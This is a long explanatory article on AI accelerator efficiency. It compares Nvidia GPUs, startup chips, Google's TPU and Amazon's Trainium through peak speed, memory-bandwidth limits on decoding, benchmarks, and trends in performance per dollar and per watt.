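# AI chip startups, accelerator efficiency and the growth of computing power for AI

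## What chip efficiency means and why startups were expected to raise it

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs neural networks much faster than an ordinary processor. The most widely used accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. GPUs were first designed to draw images, and programmers can use them for many kinds of parallel calculation. Since about 2016, startups including Graphcore, Groq, Cerebras and Etched have designed more specialized chips that do little except the arithmetic of neural networks, and have promised more computation per dollar and per watt. This matters beyond the chip industry because the amount of computation developers can afford strongly affects how capable their AI systems become.

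### The 2018 forecast

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated how much arithmetic had gone into the best-known AI training runs since 2012. The amount in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold a year, and had grown more than 300,000-fold in total. Doubling every two years, the usual Moore's Law rate for the number of transistors on a chip, would have produced a sevenfold rise. The post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, and AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) and some of the early replies use that figure.

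Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of this growth to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and employers who kept paying for them. Better chips had contributed less. The two believed that the largest training runs of the time used hardware that cost a few million dollars. The world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so budgets could still rise a great deal.

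Amodei and Hernandez cited startups as one reason the trend could continue. Many startups were developing chips for AI, and some claimed that within one or two years they would achieve "a substantial increase in FLOPS/Watt", meaning more arithmetic operations per second for each watt of power. Amodei and Hernandez added that this measure is correlated with operations per second per dollar. They did not name the startups, quantify the increase or endorse the claims, and they expected physics to limit chip efficiency eventually. They concluded only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

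One reply, *On AI and Compute*, relayed an objection by the researcher Ryan Carey that the compute a dollar could buy was growing about 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in the largest projects. Most of the trend therefore came from rising spending, and no company can multiply its spending by ten every year for long. If Carey was right, chip efficiency had contributed little up to 2018 but would have to account for more of the growth once budgets stopped rising so fast.

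### Why specialised chips looked promising

The startups' case began with a change in the physics of ordinary chips. A transistor that switches on and off draws power in proportion to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the switching frequency. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of k, capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of k, frequency can rise by k, and the power per transistor falls by k². The same area now fits k² as many transistors, so it draws the same power as before and does k³ as much work. This pattern is called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, and it held for about thirty years.

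Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s. Transistors kept shrinking, but Google's chip designers explained in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* that current and voltage could not keep dropping without making the transistors unreliable. If voltage stays fixed, shrinking transistors by a factor of k and raising their frequency by the same factor multiplies the power per square millimetre by k², and the chip overheats. Architects had also run out of efficient ways to execute several instructions of an ordinary program at once. Single-threaded processor performance grew by 52% a year in the 1980s but by only 3% a year in 2018, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, which draws on a lecture John Hennessy and David Patterson gave that year. In the abstract of a talk at an O'Reilly conference, Patterson wrote that accepting the slowdown offered "breathtaking opportunities"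 to designers of specialised chips.

A specialized chip could save energy that a general-purpose processor spends on work other than arithmetic. To add two numbers, a general-purpose processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, schedules it, brings the numbers in through several layers of memory and stores the result. The addition uses only a small part of the energy. A neural network mostly needs multiplications and additions inside large matrix products, in an order the designer knows in advance. A chip built for that job can start thousands of operations with a single instruction and pass numbers directly from one arithmetic unit to the next. In a slide headed "no magic", Hennessy attributed the gain to less control hardware, better use of memory bandwidth, and lower numerical precision, with 8- to 16-bit numbers in place of 32- or 64-bit ones.

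The argument for specialised chips is strong when they are compared with ordinary processors, but the startups had to beat GPUs, which already spread their control hardware over many parallel calculations. In 2017 Nvidia also added units for matrix arithmetic, called Tensor Cores, to its V100 chip, so buyers could get part of the gain from specialisation before most of the startups had a product.

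### Performance per dollar and per watt

Performance per dollar is a chip's speed divided by its price, and performance per watt is its speed divided by the power it draws. The price can be the purchase price, the manufacturer's production cost, or the total cost of ownership, which adds power, cooling, networking and operation over the chip's life. A startup that compares its production cost with Nvidia's selling price counts Nvidia's profit margin as an efficiency gain.

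The research organisation Epoch AI found in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that computation per watt and computation per dollar had improved at about the same rate, as Amodei and Hernandez assumed. Each dollar spent on AI chips therefore still buys chips that draw roughly the same number of watts. But a particular design can improve one ratio more than the other, and buyers weigh the two differently. An operator already drawing all the power its electricity connection can supply cares about tokens per second per megawatt, even if the chips cost more.

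Speed is the harder quantity to determine. Manufacturers quote peak speed in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), which they calculate by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can do per clock cycle and by the clock frequency. Halving the precision of the number format roughly doubles the peak speed. A chip reaches its peak only when every unit has work in every cycle. Where Amodei and Hernandez could not count operations directly, they usually assumed GPUs had delivered 33% of peak. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that starts their series, this assumption gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day), compared with 0.0054 from a direct count.

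Peak speed can mislead by much more when chips run finished models, which engineers call inference. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database converts chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit speed, but Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy for real performance. In November 2026 it published an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives the index's main result, that Nvidia's GB300 has 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100 but about 25 times the capacity for running AI agents. Each GB300 has 1.9 times as much capacity when Nvidia links 72 of them together as when it links eight.

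### Prefill, decode and the memory limit

The gap between peak and delivered speed comes mainly from the way language models produce text. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. When a request arrives, the chip first processes the whole prompt in parallel, a phase called prefill. Each weight loaded from memory is used in calculations for thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic units stay busy and their speed determines how fast prefill runs.

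The chip then generates the answer one token at a time, in a stage called decode, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. For every new token, the chip rereads the weights and reads the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the work at about two operations per byte of weights read, far too little to keep a GPU busy. A commenter on *How much AI inference can we do* reported that a server with eight H100s running Meta's Llama 3 70B processed about 100,000 input tokens per second but generated perhaps 3,200 output tokens per second, in a setup the commenter did not consider well tuned.

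Engineers express the limit with the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to both phases. The achievable speed is the smaller of two numbers: the chip's peak speed, and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the operations it performs per byte read. For one user in the decode phase, the bandwidth term is the smaller by a wide margin, and it reduces to a simple ceiling:

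tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte (8 bits), takes up 70 gigabytes. A chip serving one user must read all of it to generate each token. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and reads from it at 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Dividing 3,350 gigabytes per second by 70 gigabytes per token gives about 48 tokens per second. At that rate the chip performs about 6.7 trillion operations per second, roughly 0.3% of its 8-bit peak. A chip that could do ten times as many operations per second, with the same memory, would be no faster for this user.

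Adding chips raises the total memory bandwidth but leaves the same share of their computing capacity idle. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a 1.6-terabyte model spread over 20 H100s. The calculations for one token take about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the model from memory takes 27 milliseconds, so the chips run at about 0.2% of their peak computing speed.

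Batching addresses this by having the chip serve several users together, so that they share each read of the weights. In the example above, the weights leave 10 gigabytes of memory free. Llama 3 70B, a model of the same size, needs about 164 kilobytes of cache per token at 8 bits, so a 10,000-token conversation takes up 1.6 gigabytes, and six users with conversations of that length just fit. The chip now reads about 80 gigabytes per decoding step and completes 42 steps per second. Each user gets 42 tokens per second instead of 48, but the chip's total output rises from 48 tokens per second to about 250.

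Sharing the weights would improve efficiency up to a batch of about 300, where the arithmetic units would become the limit, but memory runs out long before that. Each user has a separate cache, so batching doesn't reduce the reading that the caches require. With long conversations, the caches can be larger than the model itself. Operators therefore spread large models over many linked chips, partly to get enough memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* points out that a buyer who needs GPUs only for their memory has to pay for their arithmetic units too.

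The ceiling on decoding speed can be raised, but real systems fall short of it. In speculative decoding, a method that needs little computation guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them in one pass, so one read of the weights may yield more than one token. Chips also lose time starting small programs and waiting for one another. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) models decoding with four hardware properties: bandwidth, memory capacity, arithmetic speed and the delay in synchronising chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* show how large the loss can be. An eight-GPU server with Nvidia's B200 chips has 64 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and the Chinese model GLM-5 must read about 42 gigabytes per token at 8 bits, which implies a ceiling near 1,500 tokens per second. The best conventional software reached 136 tokens per second at that precision, while TileRT, a program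 that stays running on the GPU throughout decoding, reached 494.

### Throughput and interactivity

Larger batches raise a chip's throughput, the total number of tokens it produces per second, but lower interactivity, the number of tokens per second that one user receives. Throughput largely determines the cost of a token, so operators have to choose between cheaper tokens and faster responses. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second, which made each token about thirty times as expensive to produce.

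A chip's efficiency at inference is therefore a curve relating cost per token to output speed. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculated such curves for popular models by searching, at each cost per token, for the batch size and the division of work among chips that gave the fastest output. One chip can be cheaper for slow bulk work while another is cheaper for fast replies. A company can also report high throughput at one setting and high speed per user at another, though no customer could get both at once. Nexithon Technologies gives an example from Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user received 32 per second and could wait more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, each user received 161 tokens per second, and the total was 804.

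### What MLPerf and InferenceX measure

MLPerf is a family of tests from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the results for review. MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs fixed models in an offline mode, where all requests are available from the start, and in a server mode, where requests arrive over time and the system must answer within set delays. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported that the September 2026 round included DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 2 70B. MLPerf Endpoints, which appeared in November 2026, uses long coding and office tasks and records results at many levels of load, so systems can be compared at equal interactivity.

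The measured gain from one chip to the next depends heavily on the test. In the September round, Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300. On MLPerf Endpoints, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Vera Rubin had more than ten times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user, though the Vera Rubin results were provisional. Software also affects the results. HardverFokusz.hu reported that Nvidia had achieved performance gains of up to 1.6 times through software since the previous round.

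SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, runs the InferenceX tests on real hardware and publishes the code and logs. Its *About InferenceX* lists the measures: interactivity, throughput per chip and per megawatt, delay before the first token, cost per million tokens and energy per token. The older tests used fixed-length prompts and answers, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, called that an inaccurate picture of real use and added a test that replays the pattern of recorded coding sessions, with long histories, pauses and heavy reuse of the cache. InferenceX covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, but lists none from Groq, Cerebras or Etched. These are the startups whose claims most need checking, and InferenceX has no like-for-like figures on their chips' cost or energy use.

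## Nvidia's GPUs, the trend that challengers must beat

Nvidia sells more than 90% of data-centre GPUs, and it has continued to specialise them since it added Tensor Cores in 2017. Its main data-centre chips have been the P100 (2016), V100 (2017), A100 (2020), H100 (2022), B200 (2024) and B300 (2025). The B200 and B300 belong to the Blackwell generation, and the GB200 and GB300 are the same GPUs paired with an Nvidia CPU. The next generation, Rubin, followed in 2026.

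### Matrix units

A GPU consists of many small processors, each with its own arithmetic units. An ordinary unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Each processor sends the same instruction to a group of these units, which apply it to different data.

Tensor Cores work on whole matrices instead. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version multiplied two 4×4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and added a third matrix to the product. Each of the 16 entries in the result needs four multiplications and four additions, so one Tensor Core did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Later versions handle larger matrices. Epoch AI lists the V100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers as 31 trillion operations per second on the ordinary units and 120 trillion on the Tensor Cores.

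The matrix instruction also saves energy, because the chip fetches and decodes one instruction for many calculations. In the conference talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally (2023) put the overhead of an instruction at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), based on an older manufacturing process. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is twenty times the energy of the arithmetic. A Tensor Core instruction has the same overhead but does 110 picojoules' worth of 16-bit arithmetic, or 160 picojoules' worth in the 8-bit version.

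These figures considerably weaken the startups' original argument. On an ordinary processor, a 16-bit addition needs 0.03 picojoules, but the instruction that performs it uses 250, so a specialised chip can remove almost all of the energy use. Removing all the overhead from a Tensor Core instruction would save 30 picojoules out of 140, or about 21%. For the 8-bit instruction, the saving would be 16%. A challenger has more to gain by moving data shorter distances. In Dally's figures, reading 32 bits from external memory uses 640 picojoules, while reading them from a small memory on the chip uses 5.

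### Smaller numbers

AI developers have learned to train and run neural networks with shorter, less precise numbers, which need much less hardware. A multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's table, a 32-bit integer multiplication uses 3.1 picojoules, while an 8-bit one uses 0.2 and needs a multiplier with about a twelfth of the area. Shorter numbers also load faster from memory, which speeds up decode.

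Nvidia gradually added support for smaller number formats. The P100 added hardware for 16-bit numbers, where earlier GPUs had used 32 bits for neural networks. Tensor Cores soon supported 8-bit integers, the H100 added 8-bit floating-point numbers, and Blackwell added 4-bit ones. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, too few to represent both very small and very large weights. Nvidia's NVFP4 format therefore gives every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which the chip multiplies by as it calculates. The scale factors raise storage to 4.5 bits per number.

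Rubin supports an even smaller format. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, explain that it stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values. Each block of 512 weights shares one table, for a total of 3.125 bits per weight. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, would take up about 1,090 gigabytes in this format, compared with 1,490 gigabytes at 4.25 bits per weight. The chip still multiplies in 8 bits after looking up each value, so the format reduces the data read from memory but does not speed up the arithmetic. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from lower precision have already been taken and that there is little or no room to shrink the formats further.

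### Where the thousandfold gain came from

Dally's talk also broke down a decade of progress. Nvidia's K20X chip of 2012 had a peak of 3.94 trillion operations per second, and the H100 reached 4,000 trillion, about a thousand times as many. A year later, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, with 20,000 trillion.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
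|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Richer instructions, including Tensor Cores | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Chip area | not listed | 2× |
| Total | about 1,000× | about 5,000× |

The manufacturing process went from 28 to 5 nanometres between the K20X and the H100, which contributed a factor of only 2.5, or less than 10% a year. The Next Platform, a trade publication, took even that factor to include higher clock speeds. Nearly all the rest came from design. This helps startups, which lose little by using a slightly older and cheaper process. But Nvidia has already made the largest design improvements, and some of them, such as going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers, work only once. The extra chip area in the B200 came from joining two pieces of silicon, each as large as current equipment can print.

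Speed figures that assume sparsity deserve particular caution. Since the A100, Tensor Cores have been able to skip half the multiplications if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which doubles their theoretical peak speed. According to Ibarra and colleagues, nobody used this feature, because developers would have had to remove weights and retrain their models. Rubin can apply the same pattern to intermediate results while a model runs, without retraining, but Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy.

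The thousandfold figure compares 32-bit arithmetic with sparse 8-bit arithmetic. More complex instructions and better manufacturing processes together account for a factor of about 31. Power consumption also rose, so Dally put the B200's gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, a quarter of its gain in speed.

The same problem affects "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia's 2024 version showed a thousandfold gain in eight years, but it compared 16-bit arithmetic on the P100 with sparse 4-bit arithmetic on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the gain amounts to 138% a year. Across 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, they found that peak 16-bit speed without sparsity grew by 62% a year. For chips that predate 16-bit hardware, they used the 32-bit speed.

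### Seventy-two chips in one machine

Chips that share a large model have to exchange results many times for each token. In a server with eight H100s, each GPU can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the others over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection. The network port to other servers carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction. Operators therefore had good reason to keep the most frequent exchanges within one server.

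Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system extends the fast connection to a whole rack. It links 72 GPUs through switches, at 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU and 130 in total, so the GPUs can pool their memory. Eight B200s together have 1,536 gigabytes, so Kimi K3's 1,490 gigabytes of weights would leave less than 50 for the caches of all conversations in progress. A rack of 72 has about 13,800 gigabytes, which would leave more than 12,000 and let the operator run much larger batches.

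Rack-scale links also suit models that are partly divided into "experts", with each token using only a few of them. The operator can place different experts on different GPUs, so that each GPU reads only the weights of its own experts and one read serves tokens from users across the whole rack. But tokens then have to travel between GPUs at every layer that contains experts, which would be far too slow over an ordinary network.

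NVIDIA describes the Rubin version of this system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as "one rack-scale accelerator". A startup that wants to serve the largest models now has to match the links, the switches and the software that divides up the work, as well as build a fast chip.

### Performance per dollar

Nvidia's chips have also become more expensive, so their speed has grown faster than their value to a buyer. Epoch AI calculated how much performance each dollar bought in every quarter from 2023 to 2025. Its data cover 24 chips, from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, but none from Groq or Cerebras. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total performance sold by the total spending:

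performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The sums include every chip, so the chips with the most spending, mainly Nvidia's, influence the result most. Epoch AI defined performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1.58 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, that is about 6.1 × 10¹¹ per dollar. A chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long gets the same score, so this measure avoids the main fault of Huang's law.

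After adjusting for inflation, performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ at the start of 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Until mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100 and the similar H200, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, which went from 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. By then the GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave 49% as the current rate.

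The three-year comparison spans only one change of generation, so its result depends heavily on when Blackwell arrived. But a comparison over nine years gives a similar rate. The GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high. That is an improvement of close to 50% a year.

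Some of this gain comes from Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 runs about three times as fast in 4 bits as in 8, instead of the usual two, which raises its score. In 16-bit arithmetic, the gain over the P100 is about 130-fold, which would lower the growth in performance per dollar to about 42% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found almost the same growth, 41% a year, for 16-bit speed per dollar at launch prices, but they left out about a third of their GPUs because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips.

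Epoch AI used selling prices for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's and Amazon's it used what those companies pay their manufacturers. This makes those chips look cheaper than they would probably be for an outside buyer.

Memory bandwidth per dollar has grown much more slowly, by about 8% a year according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. A dollar's worth of hardware has therefore improved less at decode than at arithmetic. Shorter number formats have made up some of the difference by fitting more weights into each byte. The links between chips matter too. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

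### Performance per watt

Estimates of energy efficiency differ more. Rahman (2024) found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the efficiency of leading accelerators had doubled about every two years. The H100 could do up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each watt.

Epoch AI repeated the 40% figure in its November 2026 overview but also gave a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is inconsistent with it. Growth of 40% a year would mean doubling every 2.1 years. A doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of only 29% a year, and Epoch AI's own example is closer to this slower rate. It says the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, which over four years is growth of 32% a year.

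Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the peak performance of Nvidia's fastest GPU of each year grew by 55% a year from 2007 to 2025. That period includes large one-time gains from 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores, so for a company designing a chip today, 30% to 40% a year is probably a better guide to Nvidia's future gains in peak performance.

### Vera Rubin against Blackwell

The Vera Rubin NVL72 shows how much measured performance can differ from these averages. SemiAnalysis put Rubin's peak speed at about 3.5 times the GB200's in 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but only 1.6 times in 16-bit. Its memory bandwidth is about 2.8 times the GB200's. In July 2026, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's GPUs, published the first measurements of a working system. Running the DeepSeek R1 model, Vera Rubin generated ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as a GB200 system.

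Ibarra and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, compared CoreWeave's results with their own measurements of Blackwell. They began by saying that Vera Rubin had 5.4 times the GB200's performance per megawatt and 5 times its performance per dollar, but their detailed results do not support that comparison. The factor of 5.4 is relative to the GB300 when each user receives 300 tokens per second, a speed the GB300 can barely manage and the GB200 cannot reach. At slower speeds, the lead over the GB300 falls to about fourfold near 200 tokens per second per user and about twofold up to 100.

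CoreWeave's tenfold gain for Vera Rubin over GB200 applies at about 150 tokens per second per user, and the GB200 results date from 2025. Against those same results, Vera Rubin's gain is less than threefold at low speeds and about sixfold near 200 tokens per second.

Nvidia and others had also tuned Blackwell's software for more than a year by July 2026, while Rubin's was new. This works against Rubin in the July comparison, and Ibarra and colleagues expected its lead to grow. CoreWeave compared both systems early in their lives. That is a fair comparison of two launches, but a buyer in 2026 can't use it to judge how much better Rubin is than the alternative on sale. CoreWeave ran its tests on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified the numbers. The tests also used an old model and short, single exchanges, where Rubin's extra memory bandwidth helps less than it would in long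 coding sessions.

Vera Rubin's advantage in cost was smaller than its advantage in power. Ibarra and colleagues estimated the total cost of ownership at $3.57 per GPU-hour for Vera Rubin, $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. The GB200's tokens cost about 1.5 times as much as Vera Rubin's at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about three times as much at 200 to 250.

NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* has since reported much larger gains, with Vera Rubin reaching up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on recorded coding sessions. SemiAnalysis had yet to review these results, according to *NVIDIA*, an article on the news site Pulse 2.0. Nvidia measured the 30-fold gain itself, at a favourable point on the curve, so it is an upper limit. The twofold to fourfold lead is a safer estimate for ordinary use, though long sessions may well favour Rubin.

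### The GPU on sale at launch

A startup has to settle its chip's design long before it can sell the chip, so the fair comparison is with the GPUs on sale when the chip ships. Suppose it ships three years after work begins. At 49% growth a year, GPUs will by then offer about 3.3 times as much performance per dollar. A design that began with a fivefold advantage over GPUs would have only about a 1.5-fold advantage when it shipped, and one that began with a threefold advantage would already be behind.

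Timing adds to the risk, because Nvidia's gains arrive in steps. A startup that launched a chip in mid-2024 competed with GPUs that were hardly better value than those of early 2023. If the launch had slipped by a year, the chip would have competed with Blackwell.

GPUs also keep improving after buyers install them. Dally showed that software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast at training in the two and a half years after its first benchmark results. SiliconANGLE reported that CoreWeave raised the GB200's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold in three months, using optimisations it had made for Vera Rubin. A startup with few customers has fewer engineers tuning software for its chip, so it may fall further behind after launch.

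AMD's experience suggests that matching Nvidia's peak speed is not enough either. Nvidia's best GPU of 2017 was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in 16-bit arithmetic, thanks to its Tensor Cores. By 2025, AMD's best was 12% faster than Nvidia's. Del Sozzo and colleagues still judged the change too small to threaten Nvidia's position, and attributed much of Nvidia's success to CUDA, the software most developers use to program its GPUs.

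Challengers have a better chance on memory bandwidth, because Nvidia's bandwidth per dollar has grown so slowly. A startup that designs its chip around fast memory has more time before Nvidia's GPUs catch up, at least on decode. Nvidia has begun to respond there too, with a large increase in Rubin's bandwidth and a licence to use Groq's design.

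## Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium

Google and Amazon have gone further than any other buyers in replacing Nvidia's GPUs with their own accelerators. Google installed its first Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, in 2015, two years before Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores. Amazon's Trainium came later, designed by engineers from a startup Amazon had bought. Both chips do most of their arithmetic in a structure called a systolic array.

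### The systolic array

A systolic array is a grid of simple cells. In each clock cycle, a cell multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total and passes numbers to its neighbours. In the TPU's array, each cell holds one weight of the neural network. Inputs enter from the left and move right, while the running totals move down.

In this example, a 2×2 grid holds the weights 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The first input is the pair (5, 6) and the second is (7, 8). The first number of each pair enters the top row, and the second number enters the bottom row one cycle later.

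| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = 23 | |
| 3 | | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = 31 | 10 + 6×4 = 34 |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8×4 = 46 |

The bottom row outputs the final results, which are 23 and 34 for the first input and 31 and 46 for the second. The grid does eight multiplications but reads each of the four weights and four input numbers only once, for a total of eight reads. A processor that fetched both numbers for every multiplication would need 16. The grid also doesn't write intermediate totals, such as 5 and 10, to memory.

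A larger grid saves more memory reads. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid of 256×256 cells, in which each input number is read once and used in 256 multiplications. The designers chose this grid because reading a large on-chip memory uses much more power than arithmetic. With 65,536 cells, two operations per cell and 700 million cycles per second, the first TPU had a peak speed of 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its control circuits took up 2% of the chip.

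A grid can also be too large. The TPU had to split a 600×600 matrix from one of Google's networks into nine blocks of up to 256×256, which took 18 microseconds in total. A 512×512 grid would need only four blocks, but each would take four times as long, for 32 microseconds in total, because much of the grid would hold no useful weights. Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, still used 256×256 grids ten years after the first TPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

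### What Google measured in 2017

Google began the TPU project in 2013, after projecting that it would have to double its data centres if each user did three minutes of voice search a day. The goal was ten times the cost-performance of GPUs. The team designed, built and installed the inference-only chip in 15 months.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell server processor and Nvidia's K80, a GPU that Google used in the same data centres. They ran six applications, two from each of three types of neural network, which together represented 95% of Google's inference work. Each K80 card carries two chips, and the speeds below are per chip.

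| Type of network | Share of TPU use, July 2016 | TPU speed relative to K80 |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptrons, which connect every input to every output | 61% | 16.7× and 60× |
| LSTMs, which process sequences such as speech or text | 29% | 8× and 1× |
| Convolutional networks, used mainly for images | 5% | 25.4× and 26.3× |

On an average weighted by actual use, the TPU was 15.3 times as fast as the K80 and 29.2 times as fast as the Intel chip. Google kept its chip prices secret, so the paper used performance per watt in place of performance per dollar of total cost. A TPU server achieved 14 to 16 times the performance per watt of a K80 server. Excluding the host processors' power raises the gain to 25 to 29 times. The paper's better-known range of 30 to 80 times also excludes host power and covers the gains over both the GPU and the Intel chip. The range of 14 to 16 times is the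 fairer measure of the gain over GPUs, because a data centre has to power the hosts too.

Part of the TPU's speed advantage over the K80 came from a time limit. Google's developers wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds, which forced the K80 to use small batches. On the first perceptron network, the K80 processed about 13,500 requests per second within the limit, 37% of what it could do without it. The TPU processed 225,000, or 80% of its maximum. Without the limit, the TPU would have been 7.7 times as fast as the K80 on this network, instead of 16.7 times.

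The TPU was held back by memory bandwidth, which also slows language models during decode. It could read only 34 gigabytes of weights per second, so it had to use each weight about 1,350 times per read to keep the grid busy. This limit slowed four of the six applications. The first perceptron network, for example, used each weight 200 times per read, which allows about 15% of peak speed, and Jouppi and colleagues measured 13%. They calculated that a TPU with the K80's type of memory would have been about three times as fast on Google's mix of work.

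### Why the gap to GPUs narrowed

The K80 was a weak baseline for the TPU by 2017. The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* put it two generations behind Nvidia's current GPUs, and Nvidia's Ian Buck said that work on its design dated from 2009. The K80 also had no fast 8-bit arithmetic, so Google's networks ran on it in 32-bit numbers. Much of the TPU's lead therefore came from using 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia could adopt too.

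Nvidia had already done so in the P40, a GPU that reached 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 250 watts. Huang answered Google's paper by comparing the TPU with this chip. DV Hardware's *NVIDIA CEO responds to Google TPU performance claims* noted that the TPU was still almost twice as fast and needed about a quarter of the power, though the P40 could also train models. The TPU's peak operations per watt of rated power were about 66 times the K80's but only about 6.5 times the P40's, because the P40 used lower-precision numbers and a newer manufacturing process.

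Tensor Cores then gave GPUs much of the remaining benefit, since they also perform many multiplications for each number they read. Google needed to add features that GPUs already had, such as fast memory and the ability to train models. By 2025 the two designs had become similar in speed and memory. Ironwood performs up to 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has 192 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 7.4 terabytes per second. Nvidia's B200 reaches about 5,000 trillion operations without sparsity, with the same amount of memory and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second.

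### From Annapurna Labs to Trainium

Amazon entered chip design in 2015 by buying Annapurna Labs, an Israeli startup that made chips for networking and storage. Annapurna's engineers then designed Amazon's server processors and later its AI accelerators, Inferentia for running models and Trainium for training them. Like the TPU, Trainium uses systolic arrays. Epoch AI reports that outside design companies such as Marvell and Alchip support Annapurna's work.

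Amazon bought a design team, not a finished AI chip. The purchase spared the team several problems that independent chip startups face. Amazon could promise large orders before a chip existed, build the servers around it and rent it out through its own cloud. It could also start with a few large customers, whose engineers would adapt their software for the chip. Trainium only had to run those customers' models at a lower cost than Nvidia's GPUs.

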